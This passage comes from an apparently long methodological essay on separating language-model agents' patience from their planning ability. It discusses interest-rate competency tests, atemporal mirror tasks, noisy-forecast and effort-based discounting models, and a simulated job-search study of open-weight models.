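where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 5%, $100 now is worth the same as $105.13 in one year or $128.40 in five. For each model, they looked for the rate that came closest to reproducing its choices. They also gave the model a reliability score, which is 1 if a single rate reproduces the choices exactly and about 0.5 if the model picks at random.

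The competency version added a sentence specifying the annual interest rate the user wanted decisions to follow. The rate ranged from 1% to 20%, and the sums offered were close to the point of indifference. At a 5% rate and a one-year delay, for example, the model should take $100 now rather than wait for $104 or $105, but should wait for $106 or $107. A model that always waited would get only half of these choices right.

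| Model | Competency | Implied rate | Rate at one month | Rate at five years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.00 | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1.00 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.00 | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 |

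*Selected results from Fish and colleagues. Competency is the share of correct answers when the prompt gave an interest rate, and the other columns come from the open version.*

All 15 models that took this version scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on competency. (Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro by then.) When the prompt gave no rate, the implied rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or annual discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.89.

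Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the clearest case. It applied almost any rate correctly when given one, but when free to choose, it behaved as if its own rate were 11.3%. An inability to compare sums at different dates therefore doesn't explain why it took the early money more often than most other models. Its default differed in some way, though not necessarily in patience.

The model's implied discount rate fell from 24.8% for a one-month delay to 9.0% for a five-year delay. Fish and colleagues suggest that the trouble of dealing with a later payment might make short delays look worse. That would explain part of the pattern. A model that discounted at 9% and also required $1.34 for the trouble would match the observed rate at one month, but its implied rate at one year would be about 10.2%, below the observed 12.0%. Hyperbolic discounting is another possible explanation.

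In one of 20 runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that 5% a month is a very high annual rate, so it had apparently not overlooked the gain. The reasons it gave were that the user might need the cash, the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and the mental effort of waiting would outweigh $5 for most users. An explanation from one run is weak evidence of what caused the choice, but an experimenter could remove most of these reasons by guaranteeing payment, delivering it automatically and saying that the user has no urgent expenses.

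The rates near 5% may reflect the model's estimate of market returns rather than patience. Even a perfectly patient user who can earn 5% in a savings account should choose $100 now over $104 in a year, because the $100 would grow to about $105 by then. The model may be applying this reasoning on the user's behalf. Using tokens that the agent can't invest avoids this problem.

The models date from May 2024 to November 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Fish and colleagues ran the competency version in January 2026, up to a year after they collected some of the older models' open answers. They used fixed model versions, so the delay probably made little difference. A new experiment should still mix the two conditions in random order, so that a change in the provider's service isn't mistaken for an effect of the objective.

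### What a high competency score leaves open

A model can get a perfect score on the interest-rate test without looking ahead, because the question states both sums and both dates and the model answers only once. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give this as a reason to use such choices, since they isolate preference from effort, attention and planning. A model that passes the competency version can apply an interest rate, but it might still miss a payoff several actions away.

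Fish and colleagues also ran a multi-step test in which the agent has to balance efficiency against equality. In each of 30 periods, it assigns four workers to four tasks of different sizes. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers brings in the most revenue, but workers earn more for larger tasks, so their pay becomes unequal. Equalizing pay costs roughly 30% of the revenue. In the open version, the agent is told to pursue both goals but not how to weigh them. In the competency versions, it is told to pursue only one, either the highest revenue or equal pay.

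The models had competency scores between 0.92 and 0.98, except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.71. Greedy rules, which do whatever looks best in the current period, score in the same range. For revenue, a rule that assigns workers at random for five periods to learn how productive they are, then chooses the best assignment each period, earned 94.1% of the maximum on average. For equality, a rule that gives larger tasks to whoever has earned least so far averaged 97.0%. High revenue in one period doesn't reduce revenue in the next, so an agent that plans ahead has little advantage.

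An experimenter who wants to certify lookahead needs a task in which the greedy rule fails, and should measure competency from that rule's score upward:

competency = (agent − greedy rule) / (best possible − greedy rule)

In the rooms task, a greedy rule earns 10 tokens and the best plan earns 16. An agent that waits in 80% of runs averages 14.8 tokens, or 92.5% of the maximum, but its competency on this scale is 0.8. An agent that always takes the 10 tokens scores 0, though it earns 62.5% of the maximum. If the greedy rule earns nearly as much as the best plan, the formula turns small differences in tokens into large differences in competency, and the experimenter should choose another task.

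High competency doesn't guarantee a stable default either, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues. In the efficiency-equality test, Claude 4.1 Opus had a competency of 0.97, but when it had to balance the two goals itself, every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (full equality) to 1 (full efficiency). Its average of 0.19 hides this split. In a patience experiment, an agent that waits half the time could similarly be switching between two interpretations of the task, and its average discount factor would describe neither.

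### Each turn, in total, for a user or like a typical person

An agent that reads "maximize your reward each turn" literally takes the 10 tokens at every delay. But the instruction can also mean to keep working toward the highest reward at every turn, in which case the agent should wait for the 16. The experimenter can compare the original wording with two explicit versions, one saying that only tokens collected this turn count and the other that only tokens held at the end count. If the agent behaves as it does under the first explicit version, it probably read the original literally.

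"Maximize the total" is better but still leaves some doubt about when the total counts. An agent could read it as an instruction to keep its total as high as possible throughout the task. It might then reasonably take the 10 tokens, because waiting gives it a higher total only at step 3. Saying "only the number of tokens you hold after step 3 counts" rules out this reading. The prompt should also say that finishing early earns nothing extra, because an agent may otherwise assume that speed is rewarded.

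An agent acting for someone else has to guess what that person wants. The open question in *EconEvals* asks the agent to choose "for a user" without describing the user's savings, bills or plans. A cautious assistant might take the $100 because the user could need it, even if it would wait with its own money. Fish and colleagues tested whether the user's name mattered by adding one of 36 names to the prompt for six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in implied rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was a partial exception, with an average rate of 13.0% for names associated with women and 12.3% for names associated with men. This small difference suggests that its choices depended partly on assumptions about the user.

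Every version of the name test left the user's circumstances open, so the test doesn't establish how much the models guess about them. In a stronger test, the experimenter would tell the model that the user has savings, has no urgent expenses and will receive the later payment automatically. If the implied rate falls, some of the apparent impatience came from guesses about the user. The experimenter can also leave out the user and say that the tokens are the agent's own score and affect nobody else.

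An agent may also answer as it expects a typical person would. Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to explain their answers to the 20-cent questions. DeepSeek had first chosen to wait at question 7, where the earlier payment was 14 cents, and it initially wrote that this was where it would prefer to wait. Asked how it knew, it attributed the answer to "a model of common human decision-making" and wrote that it had estimated a discount rate often seen in such experiments. Qwen3 and Gemini gave similar explanations.

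Preferring 20 cents in four weeks to 14 cents in one week, but not to 15 cents in one week, implies a discount factor between 0.70 and 0.75 for the three extra weeks. At that rate, a dollar a year away would be worth less than one cent today. It's hard to believe that any assistant would give useful financial advice using this rate, but it is unsurprising as a guess about how people treat tiny sums. In another run, DeepSeek had switched at question 5, which implies a factor between 0.80 and 0.85. It explained that both answers were within the plausible human range.

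The model gave these explanations after choosing, and the follow-up question practically invited it to deny having preferences of its own, so they don't prove that imitation produced the answers. But other results from the same study also suggest that the role matters. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini favored later payments when told to act as an AI agent or a finance minister, but sooner ones when told to imagine being a human in a national disaster. An experimenter who doesn't specify a role can't assume that the model is choosing as itself.

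To test for imitation, the experimenter can ask one group of agents to predict what most people would choose and another to choose for themselves. Similar answers are consistent with imitation, but they could also come from an agent whose preferences happen to be typical. To distinguish the two, the experimenter should add a version that describes an unusual population, such as a town where almost everybody waits. An imitator's choices should shift toward the townspeople's, while an agent with a settled discount factor has no reason to change. Some agents might treat the description as advice, so the experimenter should also tell them that the townspeople's choices don't affect their score.

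| Possible reading | Wording to add or change | Result that supports the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current turn counts | "Only the number of tokens you hold after step 3 counts" | The agent waits more often |
| Finishing early is better | "Finishing early earns nothing extra" | The agent waits more often |
| The user may need the money | "The user has savings and no urgent expenses" | The agent waits more often |
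| The answer should be typical | "Most people in this town wait", then "most people in this town take the tokens" | The agent's choices follow the description |

*Wording tests for an agent that takes the smaller payoff when the objective is open.*

Any addition to the prompt may change the answers, so the experimenter should change one line at a time and include a control with an irrelevant line of similar length. Most of the added lines in the table point toward waiting. A line that points the other way, such as one saying the user has a bill due tomorrow, shows whether the agent is using the information or just waits more when the prompt is longer.

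An instruction meant to rule out one reading of the prompt can accidentally set the objective. For example, adding "Only the number of tokens you hold after step 3 counts" turns the task into a stated-objective condition. This can show that the agent understood the original prompt differently, but it can't measure how the agent weighs sooner against later tokens by default. To measure that, the experimenter needs neutral wording such as "There is no required way to weigh sooner against later tokens. Choose whichever option you prefer."

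### Does stating the objective make the agent plan?

The main objection to the paired design is that stating an objective may itself prompt the agent to plan. The agent would then wait more often in the stated-objective condition even though its preferences were the same in both conditions.

A prompt that mentions a score might draw an agent's attention to arithmetic it would otherwise skip. Research on people gives some reason to worry about this. In one set of experiments, telling participants the interest rate that each later payment implied appeared to reduce the discount rates they revealed. The information changed the calculation they had to do without changing the payments.

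However, a small piece of evidence from another *EconEvals* task suggests that a clearer objective doesn't automatically improve planning. An agent had 100 attempts to find the best way to spend an equipment budget. Its score depended only on its best attempt, so a bad attempt couldn't lower it. Gemini 1.5 Pro often repeated purchase plans it had already tried. Fish and colleagues then told it how many attempts it would have, and in another version also how they would judge it. Neither version consistently made it try a larger share of new plans. Its average score on the easiest level fell from 62.3 to 47.3 with the number of attempts and to 50.3 with both pieces of information, although the changes across the three difficulty levels weren't statistically significant. The test also covered only one old model, on 12 problems per level.

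One response is to state some objectives that favor near payoffs and others that favor distant ones. The prompt might say that a token loses 20% of its value with each step of delay, or half. If stating a score merely pushes the agent toward waiting, the agent will wait too often when the objective favors taking the 10. The later payoff should vary too, so that under every objective waiting is correct in some runs and wrong in others.

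| Stated discount factor | 8 tokens later | 16 tokens later | 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take (8) | wait (16) | wait (100) |
| 0.8 | take (4.1) | take (8.2) | wait (51.2) |
| 0.5 | take (1) | take (2) | wait (12.5) |

*The correct choice against 10 tokens now, with a delay of three steps. In brackets: what the later tokens are worth under the stated objective.*

An agent that waits whenever the prompt mentions a score gets all three of the 8-token choices wrong. A patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2 never sees the third room, so it always takes the 10, which is correct in five of the nine cases. Its errors in the 100-token cases show that it isn't looking far enough ahead. An agent that performs well across the table can both find the later payoff and apply whatever weighting the prompt gives it.

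The experimenter can then compare the agent's open choices with its choices under each stated factor. Suppose the agent takes the 10 over 8 or 16 tokens but waits for 100, which matches its behavior under both 0.8 and 0.5. Offering 40 tokens would distinguish the two factors, because the 40 tokens are worth 20.5 at 0.8 but only 5 at 0.5. This comparison is more informative than fitting the open choices to a perfect planner, because the agent's behavior under known objectives already includes many of its ordinary mistakes.

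This comparison still assumes that the agent looks as far ahead in the open condition as in the stated ones. Objectives that favor near payoffs can reveal a general push toward waiting, but every stated objective might prompt the same extra planning. To equalize the planning, the experimenter needs to have the agent make the same forecast in both conditions before it chooses, listing how many tokens each door leads to and at which step it would collect them. The request should use the same wording each time and not ask for a total or a recommendation.

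The experimenter should also run both conditions without the forecast. Suppose the agent waits for the 16 tokens at the following rates.

| Condition | No forecast | Forecast required |
|---|---|---|
| Objective open | 30% | 70% |
| Total stated as the objective | 90% | 95% |

*Invented rates of waiting, to illustrate the comparison.*

Stating the objective raises waiting by 60 percentage points without a forecast, but by only 25 with one. Much of the original difference therefore disappears when the agent has to look ahead in both conditions, as we would expect if stating the objective had been prompting it to plan. The remaining 25 points are better evidence of a default preference for sooner tokens, provided the forecasts are accurate and the agent isn't reading the open prompt in one of the ways described above. But a developer deciding whether to rely on the agent also needs to know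 that it ordinarily waits 30% of the time, the rate in the open condition without a forecast.

Requiring a forecast may suggest to agents that the later tokens matter, and so make them wait more often for reasons unrelated to planning. To estimate this effect, the experimenter can describe where each door leads in all runs and ask only some agents to write the forecast. Writing it gives those agents no new information, so any difference in waiting must come from the request itself or from greater attention to the payoffs. The experimenter should also report the results for every run, not only those with a correct forecast. Agents may forecast less accurately when the objective is open, and discarding the runs with wrong forecasts would leave an unusually careful group in that condition.

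Another way to equalize planning is to prevent written reasoning in both conditions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does something similar for risky choices: it makes the model answer with a single token of text and records the probability of each answer. This method suits questions that state every payoff. In the rooms task, preventing written reasoning would make the third room harder to find in both conditions, so even a patient model might take the 10 tokens each time.

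The experimenter can also check competence in the open condition, where no stated objective can affect it. Fish and colleagues did this in the efficiency-equality test by measuring how much revenue or equality an agent wasted, that is, how much more of one it could have had without giving up any of the other. Their measure agreed closely with the separate competency scores. The equivalent in the rooms task is a third door that leads to 12 tokens after the same three steps as the 16, so impatience can't explain choosing it. If the agent chooses the 12 more often when the objective is open than when the prompt states one, it is planning less well in the open condition, and the experimenter shouldn't attribute the whole difference in waiting to impatience.

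## Keeping the calculation and removing the delay

Even when the objective is stated, an agent that takes 10 tokens now over 16 later may be ignoring the instruction out of impatience, because the delay remains. An atemporal mirror, a problem with the same arithmetic but with every payoff received at the same time, rules this out because a preference for sooner payoffs can't affect the answer.

### Fifty dollars, shrunk twelve times

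Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, used mirrors to measure how much of people's apparent impatience is miscalculation. In the delay version of their experiment, participants valued payments such as $50 in 12 months. In the mirror, they valued an immediate payment described as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, so the correct answer is $30.64. This requires the same repeated multiplication as discounting by a factor of 0.96 a month.

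The 500 online participants did 18 tasks in both versions, in random order. Each task was a list of choices between a fixed later payment of $40 to $52 and an earlier payment that fell by $2 with each row. The row where a participant switched showed roughly what the later payment was worth to them. The delays ran up to seven years, and the mirror shrank a payment once for each month of delay. Mirror choices could earn a real bonus. The delay choices were hypothetical, which let the researchers tell participants to assume payment was certain.

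In the delay version, participants showed the usual hyperbolic pattern. They demanded a lot to wait a short time, but relatively little more to wait much longer. They showed the same pattern in the mirror, valuing payments too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many. Correct mirror answers imply a constant loss of about 39% per 12 shrinkings, but the rate implied by participants' answers fell by 4.8 percentage points with each additional 12 shrinkings, compared with 5.6 points for each additional year of delay (5.1 and 5.8 in the paper's appendix). The pattern was 86–89% as strong in the mirror as with real delays. This comparison uses only the version each participant saw first, so practice on one version can't have affected the other.

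People who undervalued payments in the mirror also tended to undervalue delayed ones. Across 9,000 pairs of matching questions, the correlation was 0.34 after removing average differences between types of question. If everyone had calculated correctly, it should have been close to zero, because the mirror imposed the same discount factor on everybody. Enke and colleagues point out that people's answers to the same delay questions, asked months apart, correlate about as well. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, so a person's mirror errors are a poor basis for correcting their measured patience.

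### Using the mirror as a baseline

A participant who takes $28 over $50 shrunk 12 times loses $2.64 and doesn't get the money any sooner, so impatience for the money can't explain the choice. The participant might also be impatient to finish the survey and calculate carelessly as a result, but that would affect both versions.

The mirror therefore shows how impatient people can look because of errors alone. Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model, with its present-bias factor β, to the mirror answers. Correct answers would give a β of 1, but the estimate was 0.85, which most researchers would read as clear present bias. The estimate for the delay version was 0.77. If errors lower β by the same proportion in both versions, the corrected β is 0.77/0.85, or about 0.9, and errors account for more than half of the apparent present bias.

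Correcting for errors can also make present bias look stronger. When the researchers moved both payments four to six months further away, participants' implied annual discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, as we would expect if they gave extra weight to immediate money. Adding the same number of shrinkings to both options in the mirror raised the rate by 3.8 points. Errors therefore can't explain this sign of present bias, and may have hidden part of it. In the token task, an experimenter can make the same comparison by offering a choice between 10 tokens now and 16 in three steps, and then a choice between 10 in five steps and 16 in eight.

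Subtracting the mirror result assumes that people make the same errors in both versions. They may not, because errors are more common when two options are close in value, and the mirror's discount factor affects how close they are. Someone whose own monthly discount factor is 0.99 faces an easier choice in one version than in the other. Enke and colleagues therefore compare how impatience changes with delay rather than its overall level.

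Subtraction also assumes that errors add to the effect of preferences. Suppose an agent chooses at random in 20% of runs. In a mirror where continuing is correct, it stops too early in 10% of runs. If the agent is so impatient that it takes the 10 tokens whenever it isn't choosing at random, it takes them in 90% of delay runs, because half of its random choices go the other way. Subtracting 10 from 90 gives an effect of 80 percentage points, even though impatience determines all of the agent's non-random choices. The experimenter should instead estimate the error rate from the mirror and include it in a model of the delay choices.

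The method also assumes that participants understood that the mirror involved no delay. Anyone who thought the shrinking payments were delayed would have shown their real impatience in the mirror too. Researchers have disputed this assumption in a similar experiment on risk, where the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 was a certain payment of 10% of $25. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reported that 75% of participants in that experiment made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the effect survives in the mean of the other 25%, though it seems to disappear in the median. That is a fairly weak defense, since a few confused people can move a mean.

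Enke and colleagues have other evidence that doesn't depend on mirrors. They asked another 645 people only about delays, repeated some questions, and had participants rate how sure they were of each valuation. When participants expressed no doubt and answered consistently, their impatience fell with delay only 10% as steeply as in the remaining answers. However, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared the logic of mirrors with confidence ratings and with tests for specific misconceptions, and found that in choices about risk the three methods classified different decisions as mistakes, so an experimenter shouldn't rely on a mirror alone.

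### Why noisy forecasts look like discounting

The mirror lists every payoff for the agent. In many other tasks, an agent has to estimate the later payoff, and noise in its forecasts can produce the as-if discounting that Gabaix and Laibson describe.

Suppose the later payoff is really worth u tokens. Before considering this particular payoff, the agent expects payoffs of its kind to average m, with variance v. It then makes a forecast s, which is correct on average but includes random noise. The noise has variance n for each step of delay, so its variance after D steps is nD. If the payoffs and the noise follow normal distributions, the agent's best estimate lies between its prior expectation and its forecast:

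estimate = m + [v / (v + nD)] × (s − m)

The noisier the forecast, the closer the estimate stays to m. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v, and writing a for n/v, turns the fraction into 1/(1 + aD). Since the forecast equals u on average, an agent with a prior expectation of zero has an average estimate of

u / (1 + aD)

This is the standard formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the agent gives later tokens full weight.

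In the token task, let v be 64 and n be 16, so a is 0.25. The agent's average estimate of the 16 tokens is 12.8 at one step, 10.7 at two and 9.1 at three. Going by these averages, it waits at D = 1 and D = 2 and takes the 10 at D = 3, the same choices as the agent with a discount factor of 0.8. Its choice can also change as the payoffs get closer. If the 10 tokens are 20 steps away and the 16 are 23 steps away, it values them at about 1.7 and 2.4 and plans to wait, but when the 10 tokens become available, it takes them.

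Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits an ordinary discounting model to enough of this agent's choices will recover the curve 1/(1 + aD) and mistake it for a preference. The curve would be exponential only if the noise grew exponentially with delay, an assumption they call "heroic". A constant discount factor that fits well over a wide range of delays is therefore some evidence against the noise explanation.

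Changing the agent's prior expectation provides a better test. If the agent expects later payoffs to average 8 tokens, it values 16 tokens three steps away at 12.6 on average, so it waits. It values 4 tokens at the same distance at 5.7, whereas a discounter would never value delayed tokens above their face value. The experimenter can give some agents practice rounds with large later payoffs and others practice rounds with small ones, paying reliably in both, and then offer every agent the same vaguely described payoff. If agents wait more often after seeing large payoffs, they are probably filling in the missing information from experience.

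Whether a mirror detects this kind of agent depends on the source of the noise. If the agent finds distant events hard to picture, the mirror removes that difficulty, so the agent will do well in the mirror but still look impatient in the delay version. If the noise comes from repeated calculation, it will appear in both. The results from Enke and colleagues suggest that calculation was the source in their own tasks, because each shrinking scattered participants' answers almost as much as each month of delay did.

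### A mirror of the token task

The rooms task, in which each room takes one day to reach, is easy to turn into a mirror by making the rooms stages of one calculation. The agent can stop at the start with 10 tokens or continue through two stages that add nothing and then one that adds 16. According to the prompt, all the stages happen at once and the agent receives the result immediately. The prompt lists the stages in the same way as the rooms, so the agent still has to follow the list to find the 16 tokens.

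| Agent | Delay version | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8, plans well | takes the 10 | continues to 16 |
| Discount factor 1, lookahead depth 2 | takes the 10 | stops at 10 |
| Discount factor 1, doubts later payment | takes the 10 | continues to 16 |

*Choices when the mirror involves no shrinking.*

The mirror distinguishes the shallow planner from the discounter, but not the discounter from the doubter, because removing the delay also removes the reason to doubt payment. An agent that passes the mirror but takes the 10 in the delay version still needs the separate tests for doubt about payment and for a miscounted horizon.

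To include the arithmetic of discounting, the experimenter can add a rule that each stage reduces the tokens' value by 20%. The 16 tokens are then worth 8.19, so the agent should stop at 10. If the last stage adds 20 tokens instead, they are worth 10.24 and the agent should continue. The experimenter needs both cases because the shallow planner gets the first one right without looking ahead to the 16 tokens.

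A mirror may prompt a language model to calculate exactly, just as a stated objective may prompt it to plan. This is mostly not a problem with human participants. In the first version of their paper, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) explained that they didn't expect participants to calculate the mirror values exactly, just as they wouldn't expect them to use a calculator for a real decision about time. They wanted to see which shortcuts people used. If a model did calculate exactly, a perfect mirror score would then be no evidence about its errors in the delay version. The experimenter should allow the same amount of written reasoning in both versions and check whether the agent followed the list to the last room each time.

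Besides calculating, an agent in a multi-step task has to remember its plan from one turn to the next, read a growing history, respond to feedback and resist changing its mind. A mirror that the agent answers in one reply removes these demands along with the delay. To see how much they matter, the experimenter can add a version that keeps the delay but has the agent commit to its whole route in one reply.

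| Version | Agent goes on to the 16 tokens |
|---|---|
| Delay, one decision per step | 40% |
| Delay, whole route chosen in one reply | 60% |
| Mirror, whole route chosen in one reply | 90% |

*Invented rates, to illustrate the comparison.*

Here, committing in advance raises the rate by 20 percentage points, and removing the delay raises it by another 30. Only the 30-point gap is between two tasks with the same number of decisions, so it is the better measure of how the agent responds to delay. The 20-point gap may come from forgetting, random slips, or present bias, since an agent that decides at each step has more chances to give in.

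The experimenter could instead keep the separate turns in the mirror. Both routes would take the same number of turns, and all tokens would arrive together at the end. This preserves the demands on memory, but feedback is harder to match. If the agent sees its total rise to 10 as soon as it stops, it may treat the higher total as an early reward. If the experimenter hides the total, the agent loses information it has in the delay version. Running the mirror both with and without the visible total would show whether this makes a difference.

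### When caring about the future takes effort

So far, we have used the mirror to separate errors in calculation from a preference for sooner payoffs. A critic could object that patience itself depends on cognitive capacity, so that an agent with too little capacity both plans badly and cares less about the future. Noor and Takeoka (2026) develop a model of this kind in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*. In their model, a person is a series of selves, one for each period, and the present self has to make an effort to empathize with later ones. It chooses how much weight to give each later payoff by balancing the payoff's value against that effort.

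For a single later payoff of R tokens, the agent chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that maximizes

w × R − cost of w

Suppose the cost is 15w² for a payoff three steps away. The best weight is then R/30, capped at 1. The agent gives 16 tokens a weight of 0.53, values them at 8.5 and takes the 10 instead. It gives 20 tokens a weight of 0.67, values them at 13.3 and waits. An agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.8 would value the 20 tokens at only 10.24. In this model, larger payoffs justify more effort and so receive more weight, which fits the common finding that people are more patient about large sums.

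Noor and Takeoka also limit the total effort available for caring about all later payoffs. Someone might then prefer $300 in two periods to $100 now, but reverse that preference when both options also include $200 in one period, because the $200 uses up some of the effort available for the $300. With a fixed discount factor, adding the same payment to both options doesn't change which one is preferred, so an experimenter can look for this reversal by adding the same tokens at step 1 to both routes.

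The objection weakens some of the evidence experimenters would like to use. Noor and Takeoka cite experiments in which people became more impatient when they had to keep something else in mind. Gabaix and Laibson cite similar results, but in their model the extra load makes forecasts worse and leaves preferences alone, so a load experiment can't decide between the two explanations. Improvement with capability is ambiguous in the same way, because a more capable model that waits more often may be planning better, or it may find it easier to give weight to later payoffs.

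The two models still differ in what the agent knows. Noor and Takeoka write that their agent faces no uncertainty, only difficulty in caring about the future. An accurate description of the later payoff would make Gabaix and Laibson's agent wait, but it wouldn't help Noor and Takeoka's agent. Noor and Takeoka's agent should also do well in the mirror, where there is no later self to care about, if it has enough capacity left for the calculation.

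Planning competence and patience are therefore different even if they draw on the same limited capacity. But if the weight an agent gives to later payoffs depends on effort, the agent has no single discount factor for every situation. An experimenter would have to report its patience along with the measurement conditions, such as the size of the payoffs, the number of other tasks the agent was handling and the amount of reasoning it could use. Noor and Takeoka's model is about people, and whether giving weight to later payoffs takes effort for language models is an open question.

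## Estimating patience and planning depth together

Most of the tests so far change one feature of a task and look at which agents respond. With enough choices from varied tasks, an experimenter can instead use *joint estimation*, fitting preference and decision-error parameters together to the same choices. Fitting only a discount factor is simpler, but the discount factor then has to account for everything the agent does, so limited planning shows up as impatience.

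### A patient job seeker who looks impatient

Suppose an agent is looking for work. Each day it gets one wage offer, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tokens a day. If it accepts, it earns that wage every day from then on. If it refuses, it earns nothing that day and gets a new offer the next. Its best policy is to accept any offer above a threshold w, the wage at which accepting and refusing are worth the same.

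Accepting a wage of w is worth w + δw + δ²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − δ). An agent that refuses can compare tomorrow's offer with w. The better of the two averages 50 + w²/200 tokens a day, where 50 is the average offer and the rest is the benefit of not having to take a bad one. This income starts a day later, so it is worth δ(50 + w²/200)/(1 − δ). Setting the two values equal gives

w = δ(50 + w²/200)

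An agent with a discount factor δ of 0.95 holds out for about 72 tokens, while one with a factor of 0.5 accepts about 27. Researchers can also observe an agent's threshold and solve for δ.

A perfectly patient agent that thinks only one offer ahead assumes it will have to take tomorrow's offer, which it expects to be 50 tokens. Losing a day's pay hardly matters to it compared with a lifetime of wages, so it accepts anything above 50 today. The formula then gives 50 = δ × 62.5, and the researcher records a discount factor of 0.80.

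| Further offers considered | Acceptance threshold | Recorded discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 100 | 1 |

*Results for a perfectly patient agent.*

With a discount factor of 0.80 per day, a token 30 days away is worth about a thousandth of a token now. The agent gives the later token full weight, so the recorded factor is badly wrong.

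Narrowing the range of offers would reveal the mistake. If every offer is between 40 and 60, the average is still 50, and the agent still accepts offers of 50 or more. But refusing bad offers now brings less benefit, so the same threshold implies a discount factor of 50/52.5, or about 0.95. The agent seems to have become much more patient, although only the spread of the offers has changed. An agent with a true factor of 0.8 would accept every offer in the narrower range.

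### Discount factors from a simulated job search

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used this kind of job search to estimate the patience of eight open-weight language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The prompt gave the daily unemployment benefit, the mean and standard deviation of the wage offers, the chance of dying on any day, and the current offer, which the model accepted or refused. The researchers varied the offer while keeping everything else fixed, and looked for a threshold above which the model accepted. They also framed the same problem as the sale of a good and as the sale of a financial asset.

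They counted a threshold only if a model with a switching point fitted the answers better than a constant rate of acceptance, acceptance was more common above that point than below it, and the error rate on each side was under 50%. They then searched for a discount factor that would produce the threshold, but often none existed.

| Language model | Experiments with a threshold | Experiments with a discount factor | Share |
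|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | 60% |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | 68% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | 43% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | 82% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | almost none | – |

*Numbers of observations in Cook and colleagues' regressions, with shares calculated from them.*

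In many of the failed cases, the threshold was below the unemployment benefit, meaning the language model would accept a wage lower than what it would have received for not working. No degree of impatience can explain this. OLMo 2's high share is misleading because the model rarely produced a threshold.

Where a discount factor existed, the averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Estimates for the same language model and story typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. Presenting the task as a job search instead of an asset sale raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by 0.46 and lowered OLMo 2's by 0.52. These results suggest that the discounting is not stable under tightly controlled prompts, contrary to the paper's introduction.

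A more basic problem with reading the estimates as patience is that the job-search prompt told the language model to maximize its lifetime income. The other versions also asked for the largest total, so these were all stated-objective conditions. The researchers accounted for the chance of dying separately, so an agent that followed the instruction and planned well would have had a discount factor of 1. A lower figure is evidence that the model planned poorly or didn't follow the instruction, and it doesn't measure how patient the model would be if left to choose.

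Cook and colleagues' regressions give weak evidence that planning was the problem. A very impatient agent cares mostly about today's income, so its threshold should stay close to the unemployment benefit. A patient agent that looks one offer ahead compares the current wage with the average one, so its threshold should follow the average and ignore the spread. For the three Phi 4 models, raising the average offer by one standard deviation raised the threshold by 42 to 48. The same change in the benefit raised it by only 4 to 11, and the same change in the spread moved it by about 1. This looks more like short lookahead than impatience, but it isn't conclusive because the size of each effect also depends on how widely the researchers varied that quantity.

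The thresholds also changed little with the chance of dying. An agent that takes this chance into account should be less choosy when it is higher, because the agent may not live to get a better offer. Only OLMo 2's threshold changed significantly, and it increased.

Steering had mixed results. Assigning the language models personas, including ones with different attitudes to risk, had almost no effect. Cook and colleagues also tried control vectors, which they added to a language model's internal activations to push it toward a concept. These moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Vectors built from the concept of risk tolerance worked about as well as vectors built from patience, so the fitted factor is probably measuring more than patience. All of these language models are now old, but estimates from newer ones would be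 just as hard to interpret.

### Adding a planning parameter

Abels and colleagues, whose persona experiments came up earlier, fit a richer equation called the Preference-Behavior Model. It begins with a utility function, a formula for how much the agent values its own tokens, its partner's tokens, equality and the environment. The equation then allows the agent to judge an action in two ways:

full-plan value = change in utility now + δ × value of the best plan from the next round on

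one-step value = change in utility now

Both values are averages over the chance events that may follow. The full plan maximizes the agent's utility at the end of the game when δ is 1, and the two values are identical when δ is 0.

An agent may plan fully on some decisions and look only one step ahead on others. The parameter ω is the probability that it looks one step ahead. If p_full and p_one are the chances of picking an action under each kind of planning, the overall chance is

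P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full + ω × p_one] + ε/n

where n is the number of available actions and ε is the chance of a lapse, in which the agent picks any action at random. Within each kind of planning, better actions are more likely, and a precision parameter sets how much more likely. A repetition parameter also makes the agent's last action more or less attractive.

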